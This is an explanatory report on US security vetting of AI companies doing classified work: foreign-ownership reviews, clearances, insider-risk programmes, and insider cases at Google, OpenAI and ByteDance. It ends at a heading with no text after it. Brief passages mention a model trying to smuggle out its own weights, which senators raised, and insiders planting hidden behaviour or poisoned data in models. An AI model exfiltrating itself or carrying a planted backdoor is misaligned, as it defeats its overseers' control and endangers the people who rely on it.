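# Security vetting and insider-risk screening of AI companies that do national security work

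## What does a government check before it lets an AI company do national security work?

Through security vetting, a government decides whether it can trust an AI company with military and intelligence work. Officials look at who owns the company, who works there, what goes into its products and how it supervises the people with access to them. Arms makers have faced similar checks for decades. The leading AI vendors are a newer kind of applicant. They sell chatbots and programming tools to the public, hire from many countries and publish research, and they now also run models on networks that carry state secrets.

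On 1 May 2026 the US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, announced agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks. The eight companies in its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* are SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. OpenAI and Google train frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, while Nvidia designs chips and Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle largely supply the computers on which models run. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), some of the eight had contracts and others were still settling the details, and the department gave no start dates or sums, so an agreement does not mean that a model is already in use.

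Use on unclassified networks is easier to count. The department opened GenAI.mil, its platform for commercial AI tools, in December 2025, and 1.3 million people had used it by May. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026) reports that in September James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, put the figure at 1.7 million out of 3 million personnel, with about half a million using it nearly every day. Mazol also promised to spread frontier models across the secret and top-secret networks, which was still a plan in September. The same week, the department's top AI officer gave a higher number, reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026). The two counts conflict, since a weekly total cannot exceed the number of people who have ever logged in. On either count, more than half the workforce has used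 the platform.

### What there is to protect

An AI company's main asset is the file that holds its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the file can run the model. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the yearly act that sets defence policy, requires the Secretary of Defense to write security rules for the AI that the department buys. The rules must cover the weights, the source code, the methods and algorithms behind the model, the data that went into it and the software for evaluating it. Methods are worth stealing because a rival who learns how a company trained one model can use that knowledge to train another.

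Unreleased models need protection too, sometimes more than the ones on sale. In spring 2026, Breaking Defense wrote that the National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos, a model that was not yet available to the public and had a reputation for strong cyber-attack skills. Section 1513 does not cover a model that sits only on its maker's own servers, because its definition covers only systems that the department has acquired.

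The customer also has its own secrets to protect: the questions officials type, the documents they upload, and what the model produces from them. Garrett Lee, who sells security software to the public sector for Broadcom, describes a hypothetical case in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. A military unit feeds a model its maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployment plans, each properly protected. Someone then asks which units will struggle over the next 60 days. The answer is an assessment of military weakness that none of the source documents contained, and it may be more sensitive than any of them.

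Governments fear theft, tampering with the product, and loss of service. These harms correspond to confidentiality, integrity and availability, which make up "AI security" in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump's June directive on AI in national security. Theft includes copying the model's weights and distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the stronger model's answers without needing to break in. Tampering can happen long before delivery, for instance through data poisoning, where someone plants material in the training data so that the model learns behaviour its maker did not intend.

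Loss of service differs from the other risks because the vendor itself can cause it. Trump ordered agencies to ensure, by contract clauses or other means, that no company or adversary can switch off, degrade or materially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Checks on ownership and personnel, which officials designed mainly to counter espionage, offer little protection here, because a company with only American owners and a fully cleared staff could still do any of those things.

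### Four checks and the agencies that run them

In the ownership check, officials look for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), meaning a foreign interest's power to direct a company in ways that could expose secrets or harm its government work. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Department of Defense, makes this judgement. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Contractors and Efforts to Mitigate Foreign Influence* (2026) quotes DCSA's definition as covering power "whether or not exercised, and whether or not exercisable", so an investor who has never interfered can still count. DCSA also handles facility clearances, which are government decisions that a company, as distinct from a person, may have access to classified information.

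Two separate bodies of law govern the checks on people. Before the government grants someone a personnel clearance, which permits access to classified information up to a stated level, DCSA investigates their history, contacts and finances. Export restrictions depend on a person's legal status, not their character. The law defines a foreign person as anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident, or a protected refugee or asylee. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"), and the company may need a licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the controls on dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls administers the controls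 on military technology.

The agency that is buying checks both the supplier and the product. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Defense Department approved ChatGPT for unclassified work only after months of security tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a ban on the department's use of AI from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, from the affiliated firm High Flyer, and from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea generally, with waivers for purposes such as research and counterintelligence. Officials can also judge a particular vendor to be a supply-chain risk, which broadly means that someone could use the product or its supplier to sabotage, spy on or disrupt a government system.

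The fourth check, supervision of insiders, is mostly the company's own job. An insider is anyone with authorised access to the company's systems, premises or information, including contractors. An insider-risk programme is the staff, rules and monitoring an organisation uses to prevent, detect and respond to harm by insiders. A company with a facility clearance must run one, and DCSA inspects it. For other AI companies, federal help is voluntary, and Trump's memorandum offers "willing" firms help vetting personnel, shared intelligence on threats and joint exercises in which friendly attackers test their defences.

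The NSA also has a role. Its director is National Manager for the government's national security systems under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12*, and Congress has told the agency to write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by foreign states. Because so many bodies apply different laws, a company can satisfy one body but not another. For example, Anthropic's model Claude was already running on classified networks when the Department of Defense labelled the company a supply-chain risk in March 2026.

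### The ladder of work

A company faces more of these checks when the work is more sensitive. The Department of Defense grades cloud services by "impact level", a measure of how sensitive the data is and how much damage a breach would do. Levels 1 and 3 no longer exist, and level 7 is a semi-official term for the most classified systems.

| Rung | What the company handles | Checks that begin here |
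|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commercial sale | No government data | Export controls, which bind every US firm |
| Impact Level 2 | Public or low-sensitivity government data | Basic federal cloud assessment; bans on named suppliers |
| Impact Levels 4 and 5 | Sensitive but unclassified data | The department's own cloud authorisation; limits on foreign staff; contractor cybersecurity assessment |
| Impact Level 6 | Secret data | Facility clearance and ownership review; personnel clearances; compulsory insider-risk programme |
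| "Impact Level 7" | Top-secret data and special access programmes | Higher personnel clearances; separate approval for each special programme |

Knox Systems' *DoD Cloud Computing SRG* (2026), a guide from a firm that sells compliance services, describes how a vendor qualifies for the middle impact levels. The office that wants the service first sets the level. The vendor then goes through FedRAMP, a security assessment that all federal agencies share, and adds the Defense Department's own controls. An outside assessor reads the paperwork, scans for weaknesses and tries to break in. The Defense Information Systems Agency reviews the results and may grant a provisional authorisation, which makes the vendor eligible to bid. An official on the buying side must then sign a further authorisation for that particular use before work can start.

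Restrictions on staff begin well below the level of secret work. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 5 (IL5)* describes rules under which a cloud provider may let only US citizens, US nationals and other US persons access the department's data at levels 4 and 5. The restriction covers only access to that data, so on its face it does not apply to an engineer at the same company who helped train the model but never works on the government service.

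At the secret level, the government vets the company as well as the service. The industrial security rules can apply before there is a contract, since they cover bids and negotiations that require access to classified information. But the company being vetted does not have to be the one that trained the model. Claude, for example, was used on classified networks as part of Maven, a military software toolkit from the contractor Palantir.

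The cloud authorisation, as Knox Systems describes it, examines a hosting service, and none of its steps checks how the company trained its model or who could alter the weights at headquarters. Congress tried to fill that gap with Section 1513, which calls for security in proportion to the harm that theft or tampering would do. The strictest tier is close to the protection of the government's own national security systems. Mondaq's *CMMC for AI* explains that the new rules will apply to vendors through procurement regulations and the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, the department's assessment scheme for contractors that hold regulated data. The section sets a deadline for a progress report to Congress but not for the rules. Its clause on insider threats covers the department's own workforce and does not mention the vendor's. Congress also told the Secretary to weigh the benefits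 of security against the drawbacks of slowing AI down.

Newer AI vendors say the military now brings them onto secret and top-secret systems in less than three months, down from 18 months or longer, according to Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*, which draws on Reuters. These vendors have an interest in speed, and their figure doesn't show which steps the department shortened. The department may have reduced waiting times or done fewer checks.

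### How an AI vendor differs from a weapons maker

An AI company sells one line of products to everybody, unlike a missile manufacturer, which sells to governments and can do its secret work in a separate, guarded building. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes military versions of ChatGPT and Grok, which are variants of services that anyone can use. Trump's memorandum pushes the two markets closer together by ordering agencies to close the gap between what the public and national security staff can get. The sensitive part of the work, training the model, therefore takes place on the commercial side of the company, before the government's version exists.

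Most of the researchers and engineers with access to the model weights hold no clearance and have never needed one. A clearance requirement for classified contracts covers the minority of staff who install and support the government service, but not these researchers and engineers unless they also do classified work.

Someone who steals a copy of an AI model's weights needs only enough suitable computers to use them, while someone who steals the drawings of a fighter aircraft still has to build a factory. The owner also still has the original weights, so nothing is visibly missing.

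Their funding is also more international. Training frontier models costs so much that companies seek investors worldwide. SoftBank of Japan and MGX of Abu Dhabi, for example, are investors in OpenAI. Officials have to review such stakes before the company can do secret work, even though the stakes do not amount to control.

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research to rank what the field should do. They argue that a small number of private laboratories now face threats from foreign states that no company can meet alone. They recommend vetting adapted to people with access to sensitive AI, but it is not among their ten most important priorities, which include tamper-resistant hardware to hold model weights. Several of them disclose that they work for firms that sell AI security services.

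## What have insiders done at AI companies?

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied thousands of pages of confidential documents about the company's AI supercomputers in 2022 and 2023. A jury convicted him in January 2026, a judge later threw out half the counts, and both sides have appealed. The trial produced an unusually detailed account of how an insider got past a large company's monitoring. The allegations in other recent cases, at OpenAI and the Chinese company ByteDance, come from a criminal charge, a lawsuit or an employer's statement.

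### What Ding took from Google

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software for the data centres where it trains AI models. The job gave him legitimate access to documents about Google's own AI chips, the Nvidia chips it also uses, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the trade secrets that the jury found he stole concerned this equipment and software; they did not include model weights.

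Ding took the files without hacking. According to The Wire China, which followed the trial, he opened confidential pages on Google's intranet, copied text or took screenshots, and pasted them into the Notes app on his work laptop. He then converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google account. He uploaded 129 files on the first day, 21 May 2022. The Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, which announced the first indictment in 2024, dates the last upload to 2 May 2023.

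Press reports give very different totals because prosecutors kept finding more files. The first indictment mentioned over 500. By the end of the trial, the government had counted 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. Prosecutors said 2,425 of those pages contained trade secrets.

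Ding was also looking for work in China. In May 2022, the month of the first uploads, he had a video call with the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up. In June, Rongshu offered to make him chief technology officer at about $14,000 a month. According to the indictment, he spent almost five months in China, from October 2022 to March 2023, and met investors there while Google still employed him.

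He left Rongshu in April 2023 and founded a company, Zhisuan, to sell software for running large clusters of AI chips. He applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that funds and trains new companies. Prosecutors said he named a Google vice president he had never met as a referee, set up a false email account in that person's name, and downloaded a voice-changing program the day before a scheduled reference call. It is unclear whether the call took place, but MiraclePlus admitted him.

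### How Google missed the copying and then found it

Google was already monitoring its staff extensively. Its security officials testified that one system logs about three trillion data points of employee activity a day, and that the software tracking uploads and downloads records six million events a day. Matt Linton, a member of the security team, explained that Ding's copying and pasting removed the details that the software used to flag a file, such as the author's identifier and the internal folder it came from, so the PDFs that reached his personal account lacked them.

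Ding also hid a trip to China in late 2023 by giving his badge to an intern, who occasionally swiped it at the office. His laptop's network address showed he was using it in China while his badge records put him in California, but Google did not notice the conflict. The intern told the court that employees often swiped in for each other after Google ordered staff back to the office.

In early December 2023, Google's security staff noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 files. Some contained information about employees, so the staff suspected that he was about to leave and recruit colleagues. An investigator, Bradley Fuller, interviewed him by video on 8 December while Ding was in China. Ding denied having another job or looking for one. After he signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files and would never use them, Fuller closed the case.

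The promise appears to have had no effect. The Justice Department says that Ding downloaded the stolen material to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He gave notice on 26 December, so the download came after the interview.

In November Ding presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing, promising on a slide to replicate and upgrade Google's computing platform, and MiraclePlus published a summary of the event. Google learned of the presentation in the last days of December from someone outside the company, whose identity is still unknown. An hour later it cut off Ding's access to the intranet. The next morning he entered the campus on a guest badge and deleted thousands of PDFs from his laptop before Google locked it. Google went to the FBI on 5 January 2024, and agents searched his house the following day, when he had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January.

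Nicholas Eftimiades, a former defence official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, called Google's handling of the insider threat "horrific". The word is harsh for the software, which Ding had found a way around, but it is a fair description of the investigation. Google had records of the uploads and the laptop's location, and an investigator spoke to Ding on a call. Comparing the laptop's location with the badge records would have raised doubts about his answers.

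### The verdict, the acquittal and the sentence

The jury took less than three hours to find Ding guilty on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors had to show that he intended the theft to benefit a foreign government or knew that it would. In June Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August he threw out the espionage counts, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

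Chhabria acquitted Ding of economic espionage because the evidence that Ding had courted the Chinese state came from the autumn of 2023, after the uploads had ended that spring. Ding had applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, discussed an investment with a state-owned company, and listed state bodies as possible customers. Prosecutors replied that a jury could infer a plan going back to May 2022. They also pointed to the December download, but Chhabria said they had never presented it to the jury as a theft. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his conclusion that by late 2023 Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Chhabria found no sign that Ding meant to give secrets to anyone in that government.

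Prosecutors asked for Ding to serve nearly six years in prison (Atkins, 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*). On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced him to a year less one day, still above the standard range of zero to six months. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, Ding must also serve two years of supervised release and pay over $189,000 in restitution. Mint reports a fine of $25,000, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports $2,500.

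The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, and Ding is appealing his conviction. On 19 October, before the courts had ruled on either appeal, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three firms linked to MiraclePlus. China's commerce ministry said that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, but The Wire China reports that Ding signed an agreement in November 2023 giving MiraclePlus a 7 percent stake.

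### A hidden microphone at OpenAI

On 13 October 2026 the Justice Department announced a charge against Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room in San Francisco. No court has convicted him. He is charged with intercepting speech, which carries a maximum sentence of five years, but not with espionage or the theft of trade secrets.

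According to The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*, OpenAI discovered the device on 30 September, about two days after someone installed it. It was the size of a thumb, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. The FBI also alleges that for about a month Alfozan had used an AI assistant at work to look up meeting rooms and their calendars.

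The conference room had no security camera, but the FBI says cameras elsewhere in the building recorded Alfozan near it almost a dozen times in September, although he had no authority to use it. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, which filmed him entering and checking behind the television, according to Associated Press' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). The company says it used its own AI models to trace the device to him. Investigators later found a similar device in his bag. A court filing mentions a one-way ticket out of the United States, according to Constantin's *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (2026).

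Attorney General Todd Blanche described the episode as an attempt by a Saudi national to steal OpenAI's communications. The FBI did not explain in its complaint why Alfozan wanted the recordings, and the published allegations do not name a government or company behind him. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. If the allegations are true, Alfozan targeted conversations, which a company cannot protect by restricting access to files.

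In the same month, OpenAI said it had fired three researchers for breaking its rules on handling sensitive information. The researchers published a letter about the circumstances of their dismissal. An employer's finding that someone broke company policy is much weaker evidence of a security threat than a criminal charge, and should not be counted as spying.

### What Congress heard in 2026

Tom Lyons, a former CIA officer, testified at a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing on Chinese theft of American technology on 22 April 2026. His organisation, the 2430 Group, helps companies defend against economic espionage. In his *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee* (Lyons, 2026), he said that the Justice Department brings ten to twenty economic espionage cases a year while thousands of incidents occur. He gave no source for the number of incidents, and his own argument suggests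 that nobody could have an exact count, because companies do not have to report such thefts.

Lyons explained why companies might not report a theft. A company that reports one has to pay for its own investigation and may lose access to the Chinese market in retaliation. A public company's share price may also fall. Accounting rules require it to disclose a loss only when the loss is probable and can be estimated, and few companies can estimate what a stolen design will be worth to a competitor. These are good reasons to think the public cases are an undercount, though they don't show by how much.

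Lyons also argued that American law punishes the people who steal trade secrets but not the companies that benefit. In three cases of theft from Apple's self-driving car programme, for example, prosecutors charged the individuals but not the companies that he says commissioned the thefts. In an older case from the chip industry, employees passed manufacturing secrets from the memory maker Micron to a Chinese state-backed firm. Micron put its losses at up to $8.75 billion, and UMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker involved in the case, received a criminal fine of $60 million. Lyons proposed giving companies that report thefts a share of the fines, tax credits for insider monitoring, and compulsory counterintelligence assessments for all federal contractors. He also wanted the federal government to authorise companies to check employees' foreign ties, which he said California's background-check law obstructs.

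His account of Ding went further than the evidence. "The technology is gone," he told the senators. At trial, prosecutors offered no proof that Ding had sent the documents to anyone, and a defence expert thought it very implausible that someone could rebuild even part of Google's system from them. Ding did share a demonstration video with MiraclePlus, and prosecutors said the product in it was Google's. So some technology may have reached China, but the trial did not establish how much, or whether anyone there could use it.

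Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, mentioned three thefts from the AI industry in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026). Only Ding's was committed by an insider. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how it develops its technology. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to the leading American laboratories.

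Toner also described a loss that rarely leads to a case, in which researchers move to another company or country and take the methods behind a model with them in their heads. Those methods can often be put in a sentence or two. When Rongshu's chairman asked Ding in 2022 whether material from Google's intranet was confidential, Ding answered that the documents were, but that knowledge was not once a person had left the job. If Ding had resigned and gone to work for Rongshu with only what he remembered, Google's logs would have contained no evidence of the loss.

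A week after the hearing, Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) includes the full letter. The senators first asked how each company vets its personnel, detects insider threats and monitors people with privileged access. They also asked how many people can reach the model weights, whether the company could protect those weights from Chinese spies, and whether it would tell the government about a theft. They treated the AI itself as a possible insider too, asking what a company would do if a model tried to smuggle out its own weights. They wanted answers by 26 May.

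They also asked how many Chinese nationals each company employs, how many of them have access to the weights, and which roles are closed to them. In support, they cited an April 2025 report, according to which China's Ministry of State Security targets ethnic Chinese people as a matter of policy and pressures those with family or money in China. Such a count would have included Ding but missed Alfozan, who is Saudi. Both men were lawful permanent residents of the United States at the time of the conduct at issue, so the export rules on foreign persons did not apply to either.

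The House Intelligence Committee took up the subject again on 21 July. Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, said that a Chinese spy agency choosing its targets today would look at companies that build frontier models. H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said that counterintelligence had fallen behind because the fight against terrorism drew resources away. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) notes that the White House has told agencies to help protect AI companies but has not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one it set up for quantum research. The witnesses argued mainly that AI companies are valuable targets, which is a sound reason to expect spying but does not show how often spies have succeeded.

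### Which insiders come to light

The known cases probably overrepresent careless people. Ding advertised Google's platform on a slide he showed to an audience, and whoever planted the device at OpenAI left it where staff found it within days. Someone who copied files, kept the job and told nobody might never appear in a court record.

Motives are also harder to establish than actions. When witnesses and senators spoke of Ding in April as a convicted economic spy, they were correct. Since the August ruling, he is legally a thief motivated by money, unless the government wins its appeal. The difference matters for vetting. A check for contacts with foreign intelligence services might have turned up nothing on Ding in May 2022, because the judge saw no sign that his colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. A check for undisclosed outside employment could have found much more,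 including a job offer, long stays abroad and a second company.

### Has an insider tampered with a model?

Almost all of the known insider cases involve theft, but at least one public allegation involves sabotage. In 2024, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, filed a civil suit in a Beijing court against a former intern, Tian Keyu, and demanded 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). It accused him of deliberately attacking the systems it uses to train large language models (Insurance Journal, 2024).

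ByteDance alleges that Tian, a doctoral student interning there, tampered with the code of a model-training project in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources (TechNode, 2024). The company dismissed him in August and says he disrupted a research project but did not affect its official projects or other business. Fortune (2024) recounts rumours on Chinese social media that he had in effect planted a virus, caused up to $10 million in damage, and sat through meetings about it pretending to know nothing.

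ByteDance alleges that the intern spoiled a training project because of a grudge over resources, which a check on foreign owners or foreign contacts would not have uncovered. Military buyers worry most about a different kind of tampering, in which an insider plants hidden behaviour in a model that customers go on to use. Spoiled training tends to attract attention because the work stops or the results get worse, but a model that misbehaves only in rare conditions could go unnoticed for a long time. The shortage of public cases of this is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tried.

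## How does a company qualify for classified work, and how is foreign ownership judged?

A company cannot apply for its own facility clearance. A government customer or a contractor that already holds a clearance must sponsor it, and there must be a contract that truly requires access to classified information. Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance* traces this rule to a single sentence in the federal regulations. The rule is circular for a start-up, which needs a contract to get a clearance but often needs to hear the military's classified requirements before it can win a contract.

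### From sponsorship to secure premises

Once DCSA accepts the sponsorship, the company has about 20 days to upload documents on its legal structure, owners and officers. Its senior managers must apply for their own clearances by day 45. *Foreign Ownership Control and Influence (FOCI), and Foreign Ownership Compliance* (Morris, 2026) gives this timetable and lists the other conditions: the company must exist and operate in the United States, have a record of lawful conduct, and not be barred from federal contracts.

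The dates are deadlines for the company, and DCSA does not publish how long its own part takes. According to Jones, the agency handles 1,500 to 1,700 packages a year and sends back 67 percent of them as incomplete, so a typical applicant loses time before anyone judges its case.

The senior managers who need clearances must be US citizens. A company with a foreign chief executive therefore has to change who runs the cleared business before it can qualify. In September, ClearanceJobs put the wait for an industry applicant at 197 days for an initial Secret clearance and 243 days for Top Secret. More than half of that time passes after the investigation ends, while officials decide whether to grant the clearance.

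Thousands of cleared companies need no secure premises because they keep no classified material on site and send their staff to work in government buildings or at other contractors. At a March meeting between contractors and the agencies that regulate them, industry representatives put the wait for approval of a company's own secure rooms at 12 to 18 months, according to ISOO's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026). DCSA takes an average of 64 days to approve a computer system for classified data. Congress has set up a pilot scheme that lets small contractors and universities do classified work on a provider's cleared systems, which spares them the cost of building a facility.

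Newer AI vendors told Reuters that they now get onto secret networks in under three months, down from 18 or more, even though a manager's Secret clearance currently takes more than three months. The vendors may have hired people who already held clearances, or they may run their models in facilities that the government or a cleared cloud company already operates. Their figure also measures how quickly a product reaches a network, not how quickly DCSA clears the company that made it.

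### Faster clearances for start-ups

On 10 September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys from commercial technology companies, announced that it will act as sponsor itself, which gives companies a way around the circular rule. *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances* (Vincent, 2026) reports that companies in a chosen field of technology will show DIU something like a product roadmap and may receive a low-cost prototype contract. If DCSA finds a company clearable, DIU will hold the clearance on its behalf for a fixed period, probably longer than a year. The company can then join classified discussions before it has won a major contract.

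DCSA has built a faster process for these venture-backed firms. Its chief operating officer, Blake Moore, said clearances now take a fifth or a sixth of the time they used to, because staff work on the requirements in parallel and use AI to sort cases. The agency does not publish a normal processing time, so outsiders cannot convert that ratio into weeks.

Clearing companies faster also gives DCSA more sites to inspect. It is supposed to review cleared sites every 12 or 18 months, and those with foreign-ownership agreements every 12. *Industrial Security* (2026), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, found that DCSA completed about a third of the reviews due in fiscal year 2023. The number completed rose from 3,618 that year to 4,634 in 2025. DCSA officials told the auditors that for every year a review is delayed, they find 1.5 to 2.5 times as many weaknesses.

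### What counts as foreign influence

Foreign investment does not disqualify a company. US policy is to allow it where national security permits, but DCSA will not grant a clearance until it has resolved any foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). DCSA's *Foreign Ownership, Control or Influence* considers a company to be under FOCI if a foreign interest has the direct or indirect power to steer its management or operations in a way that might expose classified information or harm the company's work on classified contracts. The power counts even if nobody has used it.

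Officials weigh eight factors together, looking at the company, the foreign interest and that interest's home government:

- any record of economic or government espionage against American targets;
- any record of transferring technology without permission;
- how well the parties have complied with US laws, regulations and contracts;
- the type and sensitivity of the information the company would see;
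- the source and extent of the foreign influence, including whether the holding is a majority or a substantial minority;
- security and information-sharing agreements between the two countries;
- full or partial ownership or control by a foreign government;
- anything else that shows a foreign interest could influence the company.

Officials consider all the factors on the list together, so no percentage of foreign ownership decides the outcome by itself. A small stake held by a hostile state could worry them more than a large one held by an ally's pension fund.

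Companies disclose their foreign ties on Standard Form 328 (SF 328), the Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests. They must report any foreign person who directly or indirectly owns 5 percent or more of any class of their shares, according to Mondaq's *DOD Extends Foreign Ownership, Control, Or Influence Disclosure Requirements To Unclassified Contracts* (2026). Morris describes stricter requirements in the current version of the form, in use since May 2025. A company must trace its ownership through every layer of funds and holding companies to the people or bodies that ultimately benefit, and add together holdings from the same country. It must also report foreign revenue once a single country accounts for 15 percent, down from 30 percent.

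Besides share ownership, the form covers managers who are foreign or dual nationals, foreign investors' rights to appoint directors or veto decisions, debts and contracts with foreign parties, and any laboratories or data centres abroad. A company that crosses a threshold must disclose the facts, and DCSA judges whether they amount to FOCI.

### Five remedies, from a promise to a surrender of votes

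The lightest remedy is a board resolution. It suits cases where a foreign investor has too few voting shares to elect a director and no other right to a board seat. The board formally commits to excluding that investor from classified work, and the investor keeps its shares and votes.

If the investor is entitled to a board seat but does not effectively own or control the company, DCSA uses a security control agreement. The investor keeps the seat and some say in the business, but has to accept security controls on how the company operates. The agreement does not limit the classified information the company can see.

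A special security agreement is for a company that a foreign interest effectively owns or controls. The owner may appoint an "inside director", who holds no clearance at the company. The owner must also accept outside directors, usually three, who are US citizens living in the country with no previous ties to the company or its owner. DCSA must approve each one. The outside directors and the cleared officers form a committee that oversees the company's handling of classified information and its compliance with export law. Before the company can see the most sensitive categories, including top-secret material, the government customer may have to certify that giving it access is in the national interest.

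Under a proxy agreement, US citizens whom DCSA has approved vote the owner's shares and make its decisions, except on a few matters that the rules reserve to the owner. Nobody from the parent company may serve as a director or officer. A voting trust is almost the same, but the trustees also take legal title to the shares. The company must show that it can survive as a business without the owner's help.

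A company whose foreign owner gives up its votes through a proxy agreement or voting trust can compete for any classified contract. An owner that wants top-secret business may therefore do better with one of these arrangements than with a special security agreement, which lets it keep some say in how the company is run.

All three arrangements for foreign-controlled companies disrupt everyday business. The company cannot share premises with its foreign parent, and it needs permission to use the parent's administrative services. Within 45 days it must draft a technology control plan, which sets out who may see export-controlled technology, and a plan for monitoring email, calls and video meetings with the parent.

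### What the test means for investors in AI

A reviewer would treat OpenAI's investors SoftBank and MGX differently. MGX is backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, which is directly relevant to one of the eight factors, while SoftBank is a publicly traded company. The reviewer would also consider the United States' security agreements with Japan and the United Arab Emirates.

Outsiders can learn little more than this from shareholders' names or the size of their stakes. An investor with 3 percent and a veto over the choice of chief executive may have more power than one with 10 percent and no veto. Such rights are usually set out in private agreements between investors and the company, which DCSA can read but the public mostly cannot.

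Venture capital makes ownership harder to trace, because an American fund may be investing money from abroad. Reflection, which signed one of the May agreements on classified networks, raised $2 billion in October 2025. Republic World names 1789 Capital, a venture firm in which Donald Trump Jr. is a partner, as one of Reflection's backers. A FOCI review does not deal with domestic influence, so it would not address any conflict of interest people may see in that connection. If a fund like this had foreign investors, the review would cover them.

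The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States separately reviews foreign mergers and acquisitions for national security risks. Its reviews run in parallel with DCSA's but have different timetables and considerations, so a company that takes a large foreign investment may have to satisfy both.

Suppose a customer is willing to sponsor an American AI developer for a contract at the Secret level. A foreign sovereign wealth fund owns 12 percent of the developer's voting shares. The fund sends an observer to board meetings, who can read the papers and speak but not vote. The developer also has a research office in the fund's home country.

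On the SF 328, the developer must report the 12 percent stake because it exceeds the 5 percent threshold. If another 2 percent comes from the same country through a venture fund, the developer reports a total of 14 percent for that country. The form must also list the observer's rights and the office. If customers in that country provide 10 percent of the developer's revenue, that is below the 15 percent threshold, but the developer would still have to disclose a large contract with a ministry there as a foreign agreement.

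DCSA would then consider how much power these ties together give the fund. If the fund has no right to choose a director, a board resolution might be enough. But an observer can learn the company's plans and influence discussions without a vote, so officials might treat the observer as a form of board representation and ask for a security control agreement. The fund could avoid that requirement by giving up its observer. If the fund also had a veto over the budget, however, DCSA might conclude that it effectively controlled the company despite its small holding, and insist on a special security agreement.

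The research office is a harder problem because all five remedies govern relations between a company and its investors, and the office is part of the company. The developer can easily keep classified documents out of the office, but researchers there might help train a commercial model that the developer later copies onto a secret network. A government that pressured those researchers could damage the classified work even if nobody saw any classified documents. The FOCI definition covers this danger because it includes harm to the performance of contracts, but changing the board would not prevent it.

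### Extending the review to unclassified contracts

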